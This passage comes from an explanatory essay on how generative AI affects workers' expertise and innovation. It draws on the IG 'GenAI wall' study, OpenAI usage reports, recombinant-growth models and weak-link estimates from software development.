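Someone who moves into a nearby field brings some relevant knowledge, so the distance between fields may determine how far AI can take people. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested this at a large UK firm. The firm was IG, a financial technology company, and 78 employees took part, according to *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts*, an article reposted on bobmorris.biz.

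The employees belonged to three groups. The first regularly wrote articles for IG's website. The second were marketing specialists from the same department, who had never written such articles but knew roughly what the writers did. The third were software developers and data scientists, who did unrelated work. Everyone had to plan an article, including its structure, keywords and main points, and then write it. Only some had IG's own generative AI tools.

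Planning took 23 minutes on average with AI and about 63 minutes without it, according to *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, a summary published by the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics. Writing took nearly three-quarters less time with AI.

Marketers with AI nearly matched the professional writers at developing ideas, according to Business Report's *The ‘AI wall’ is real, and it’s limiting what workers can do*. The *Harvard Business Review* describes their finished articles as almost as good too. AI improved the quality of work much less for the developers and data scientists, who knew least about the subject. Vendraminelli and colleagues use "GenAI wall" for the point where AI can no longer close the gap.

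Their explanation is that AI can supply general knowledge, such as how to structure an article, but people need experience to apply it to a particular case. A software developer may get a sensible outline from AI but fail to notice that a paragraph is wrong for IG's customers. This resembles the result at BCG, where consultants who could already code came closest to the data scientists.

The study split 78 people into three groups, each with and without AI, which leaves only about 13 people in each combination if the groups were of equal size. With so few people, it can't establish that marketers and writers are equally good, only that any difference was too small to detect. The wall is also specific to the tools of the time. Better models may move it, although people who can't judge the result themselves will still need someone else to do it.

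An idea that combines two fields has to work in both. P&G employees with AI wrote proposals that drew on both technical and commercial knowledge, but that experiment ended at the proposal stage. At IG, outsiders found the planning easier than the writing. If product development is similar, AI will increase the number of ideas that combine fields more than the number of finished products that do.

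### Tasks from other occupations on ChatGPT

Outside experiments, people decide for themselves whether to try another occupation's work. In the OpenAI report *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) examined a random sample of more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from US users in eight occupation groups, such as sales, design and engineering. They used ChatGPT to match each message to a task in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.

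Of these messages, 61.5% concerned general tasks such as writing emails, 21.8% tasks from the user's own occupation and 16.8% tasks from a different one. Excluding general tasks, the share from other occupations is 16.8 / (16.8 + 21.8), or about 43.5%. Common tasks from other occupations were calculating financial data, fixing computer problems and making advertising material.

These figures don't show how often people return to such tasks. OpenAI's second report, introduced in *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), covers more than 1.5 million messages from April to July 2026. The Chinese news service 财联社 reports in *OpenAI最新研究：打工“牛马”用上AI 工作不知不觉变多了？* (2026) that OpenAI also followed about 6,200 workers through those months. Previously tried tasks from other occupations rose from 13.1% of these workers' AI activity in April to 25.9% in July.

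Part of that rise may come from how OpenAI measured it. Nobody can repeat a task until they have tried it once, so if the record starts in April, the share of repeated tasks will grow over the following months even if people's habits stay the same. The same problem affects counts of new combinations, because each person starts with no combinations on record.

A comparison between workers is more informative. Of those who used AI for a particular task from another occupation in one month, 23.6% used it for the same task the next month, compared with 8.4% of similar workers who had not. Some tasks do become regular, and OpenAI reports that some activities are repeated more than others. But about three in four workers did not use AI for the task again the following month. For those who did, the task may always have been part of their job, since the official database does not list everything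 that a particular marketer or salesperson does.

When people use AI for work outside their own field, they also seem to ask less often for explanations and instructions, and more often give background information and ask for checks, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI研究：AI正推动员工承担更多跨职业任务* (2026). OpenAI describes this as borrowing expertise. In the experiments on learning, people who asked for solutions without explanations tended to learn least. If that holds at work, many employees are adding tasks to their jobs without learning to do them alone.

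All these data come from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in showing that ChatGPT broadens what employees can do. OpenAI also chose the definitions and used its own model to classify the messages. The figures cover only people who use ChatGPT, and they don't measure the quality of their work.

An independent study by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared chat logs with a nationally representative US survey and found that measures from logs tend to put too many conversations in general categories. If OpenAI's method does the same, its figures miss some tasks that belong to particular occupations, and the true share from other occupations could be higher or lower than 43.5%. The study also found that fewer than half of workers use generative AI for most of the tasks where anyone uses it.

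The tools in the learning experiments mostly answered questions in a chat window, but more people now hand whole tasks to agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents than from chat assistants, because users can hand over the work without thinking through a question about it.

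## From individual novelty to innovation in the economy

The new combinations that AI leads people to try benefit the economy only if some become products or methods that others use. Economists modelled this step long before generative AI existed, and in most of their models a larger supply of ideas is not enough to raise growth for long.

### More combinations than anyone can develop

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) presents a mathematical model of economic growth in which new ideas come from combining old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plants to breed better ones. Each useful new idea can then be combined with others.

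As with software libraries, the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the stock itself. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, point out that if this number were the only limit, the growth rate would keep rising, which they consider unrealistic. Weitzman's limit is the cost of development. Let *H* be the number of new candidate combinations in a period, *R* the money spent on developing them and π(*R*/*H*) the probability that a candidate becomes useful when it gets an equal share of the money:

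useful new ideas = *H* × π(*R*/*H*)

The probability is zero if nobody spends anything. It rises with spending, but by less and less.

Suppose the stock of ideas grows by 10% and each candidate innovation is a pair of existing ideas. Going from 100 ideas to 110 creates 1,045 new candidates, and going from 1,000 to 1,100 creates 104,950. That is about 100 times as many, but an economy that has grown tenfold can spend only about ten times as much on them, so spending per candidate falls to about a tenth. Eventually growth depends on the research budget and hardly at all on the number of candidates.

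AI could increase the number of candidates or reduce the cost of developing each one. The next table compares these effects, using a budget of 100 and an invented probability formula, 1 − *e*^(−*R*/*H*), that meets the model's conditions.

| Candidates | Useful ideas | Useful ideas if development costs half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 63 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 181 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 198 |

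Someone with 10 candidate ideas runs out of ideas before money, so having 100 yields about six times as many useful ones. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only about 5%, while halving the cost of development nearly doubles the number of useful ideas. A tool that suggests combinations is therefore worth more to a small firm with one product idea than to a drug company with thousands of untested compounds.

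In Tsur and Zemel's model, people choose how much to invest in research, and an economy that starts with too little capital eventually stagnates, even if it has the potential to grow.

Each extra candidate also tends to add less value, because the best idea so far becomes harder to beat. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2021) models ideas as draws from a distribution in which very good ones are rare. If their values follow an exponential distribution, the best of 10 is on average 2.9 times as valuable as an average idea, the best of 1,000 about 7.5 times and the best of a million about 14.4 times. Even if somebody could test every combination, very rapid growth in their number would improve the best one only steadily.

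### The burden of knowledge

To combine two ideas, someone has to know both or work with a person who knows the other. Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, argues that this gets harder with every generation, because each has more to learn before it reaches the frontier of knowledge. Inventors can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and specialists need teams. Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

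Benjamin Jones looked for these responses in US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average team grew from 1.73 to 2.33 inventors. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade, and people who invented alone became about 6% less likely per decade to change fields between patents. Teams were larger in fields where patents built on more earlier work. The ages come from public records that covered only a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and that quarter was not a random sample.

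The burden of knowledge could explain why productivity growth did not accelerate during the twentieth century even though the number of researchers rose enormously, but economists still disagree about this. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation, describes new research by Teresa Fort and colleagues that casts doubt on whether ideas are getting harder to find. If they aren't, using AI systems as additional researchers may address the wrong problem.

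### AI as a way to search among combinations

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, built the burden of knowledge into a growth model and asked what AI would change. They wrote before ChatGPT and had other kinds of machine learning in mind. In their model, a researcher has access to *A*^φ of the world's *A* pieces of knowledge, where φ is between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5, a researcher can use 100 of 10,000 pieces, or 1%, but only 1,000 of a million, or 0.1%.

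With *n* accessible pieces of knowledge, a researcher can form 2^*n* combinations. Ten pieces give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million, nearly all of them worthless. AI can raise φ by finding relevant knowledge, as a search engine for scientific papers does. It can also predict which combinations are worth trying. Atomwise, for example, uses AI to predict which molecules could become drugs.

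In this model, better access to knowledge (a higher φ) permanently raises growth. The long-run growth rate is λ*g*/(1 − φ), where *g* is population growth and λ falls as researchers duplicate more of one another's discoveries. If *g* is 1% and λ is 1, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts growth from 2% to 2.5% a year.

In Agrawal and colleagues' model, better prediction speeds up growth only for a time, because they assume that the growing complexity of the search eventually overwhelms any technology. Without this assumption, even a small lasting advantage in prediction would eventually make growth accelerate without limit. We therefore can't use the model to determine whether a boom from AI would fade.

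In this model, access includes what a researcher can look up when needed, so it would also include the temporary expertise that consultants gained from ChatGPT. Generative AI probably gives people wider access to knowledge, but the evidence that it helps them choose is much weaker. At P&G, people with AI had better ideas but were worse at picking the best one.

The model can also illustrate how a fall in collective diversity would reduce research output. If *L* researchers duplicate some of one another's work, they achieve as much as *L*^λ researchers who don't. With λ = 0.75, 100 people achieve as much as 32 would without duplication. If AI led them towards the same ideas and λ fell to 0.70, they would achieve only as much as 25. Nobody has estimated whether λ has changed.

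In later work, Agrawal and colleagues looked more closely at testing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023), a predictive model ranks candidates so that innovators know which costly tests to run first. In *Superhuman science* (2022), they showed that better prediction can either increase or decrease the demand for testing. Suppose each test costs $1 million and 1 in 100 candidates works. A company that needs one success worth $150 million will run about 100 tests, or about 10 if AI improves the odds to 1 in 10. If the success is worth only $50 million, the company will run no tests without AI and about 10 with it.

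### The weak-link argument

A weak link is a stage of production that holds back the whole. To estimate how much this matters in software, Demirer and colleagues used a formula that combines the output of one stage with the human effort at the next:

*G* = [*w* × *A*^ρ + (1 − *w*)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

AI multiplies the output of the earlier stage by *A*, and this multiplies the output of the next stage by *G*. The weight *w* is the importance of the earlier stage's output relative to human effort. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. At σ = 0, people need the two in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

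Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With equal weights, doubling AI output gives:

*G* = [0.5 × 2^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21

Doubling AI output raises total output by about 21%. If AI output becomes unlimited, *A*^(−3) shrinks to zero and *G* approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. Total output can therefore never rise by more than about 26%, and the first doubling brings most of that gain.

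The next table shows the rise in total output for other elasticities, again with equal weights.

| Elasticity | AI output × 2 | AI output × 10 | Unlimited AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 155% | 700% |
| 1.00 | 41% | 216% | no limit |

The elasticity makes a modest difference when AI output doubles but an enormous one when AI output becomes very large, so small gains today are a poor guide to what much more capable AI would do.

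The elasticity of 0.25 comes from one study of software, and Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised. They chose the elasticity and the weight that best fitted the effects of autocomplete alone, and assumed both were the same at every stage. They estimated the weight at about 0.75, not 0.5. With that weight, doubling the output of one stage raises the output of the next by 43%, and an unlimited increase raises it by 59%.

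But in the model, code passes through five more stages before release, and the gain shrinks at each one. Applying the formula five times gives a maximum rise in releases of about 9%, even with unlimited code. The measured rise with autocomplete was 10%, so autocomplete had already increased releases by about as much as faster code-writing alone could.

Releases rose by 20% with sync agents, which are coding agents that work alongside a developer. Demirer and colleagues think these agents also help with later stages, such as preparing changes for review, so the limit calculated for autocomplete doesn't apply to them. Their formula assumes that human effort at the later stages stays fixed. But a programmer who saves an hour writing code can spend it on reviewing, so the true limit is probably higher even for autocomplete.

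### Will testing become cheap?

Optimists expect AI to take over more of the review and experimentation that now hold back new ideas. The formula partly supports this view, because output would double at any elasticity if AI doubled both the amount of code and the effective effort spent reviewing it. If AI did all the work at every stage, human effort would no longer limit output. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and released software to narrow as tools handle later stages.

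The optimists' case is strongest where a computer can check the result. An agent can run a program's tests hundreds of times at little cost, which lowers the cost of development in Weitzman's model. According to *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), many heads of AI companies go further and believe that superintelligence will remove bottlenecks, and some predict a century of progress within a few years.

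Kapoor and colleagues disagree. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will do more to determine how fast society changes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet, transformative technologies that they still call "normal".

Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and six to test. Instant discovery would cut the total from ten years to six, and any further gain would have to come from faster trials. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and how regulators might change their procedures.

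Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In the group's first evaluations, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. The group plans to repeat these evaluations with better models, so the result may not last.

The two sides disagree more about what happens at the later stages than about the weak-link formula. Even an AI system that reviewed code perfectly would not affect releases at a company that required a person to approve every change. Managers could drop that rule within months if they came to trust the system, but a trial that has to follow patients for five years would be much harder to shorten. Optimists are therefore more likely to be right about software than about medicine, at least at first.

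### Which predictions the data can test

Researchers can test several of these predictions with existing records. Software data support the prediction that gains shrink on the way to release, and researchers could repeat the analysis with newer agents to see whether more of the gain now reaches release. They could also measure whether proposed changes wait longer for review. Weitzman's argument suggests they would if people produce more than their colleagues can process.

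If AI lightens the burden of knowledge, individuals should move between fields more often and small teams should manage projects that once needed large teams. This would reverse the trends that Benjamin Jones found. Such a change could appear quickly in code histories and preprints, but it would take longer to appear in patents because the patent office needs time to grant them. The early evidence from Copilot is mixed because maintainers with free access worked more on their own, while projects that used it attracted more contributors.

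Testing whether AI increases the number of useful ideas is much harder. The stock of ideas in Weitzman's model includes only successful ones, but a count of new library combinations also includes failed experiments. Researchers could count only the new combinations that other programmers later adopt, as Mészáros and Wachs did with Stack Overflow posts, and compare developers who use AI more with those who use it less. For company ideas, they would need to know which proposals reached customers and how well those products sold. Both measures take years to collect.

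The Yale economist Songyuan Teng asks whether recombination crowds out fundamentally new ideas, and even a good count of adopted combinations would not answer that. The GitHub preprint found more combinations new to the world but no significant rise in new libraries. If developers put less effort into building new components, they would have less material for later combinations, but so many pairs of existing libraries are untried that any shortage could take a long time to appear.

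National productivity statistics include the value of innovations that people adopt, along with everything else that affects productivity. Agrawal and colleagues cite Robert Gordon's estimates that US total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 0.57% a year from 1970 to 1994, 1.03% from 1994 to 2004 and 0.40% from 2004 to 2014. Growth varied this much before generative AI existed, so if AI-assisted innovation added a few tenths of a percentage point, economists would struggle to separate its effect from other changes.
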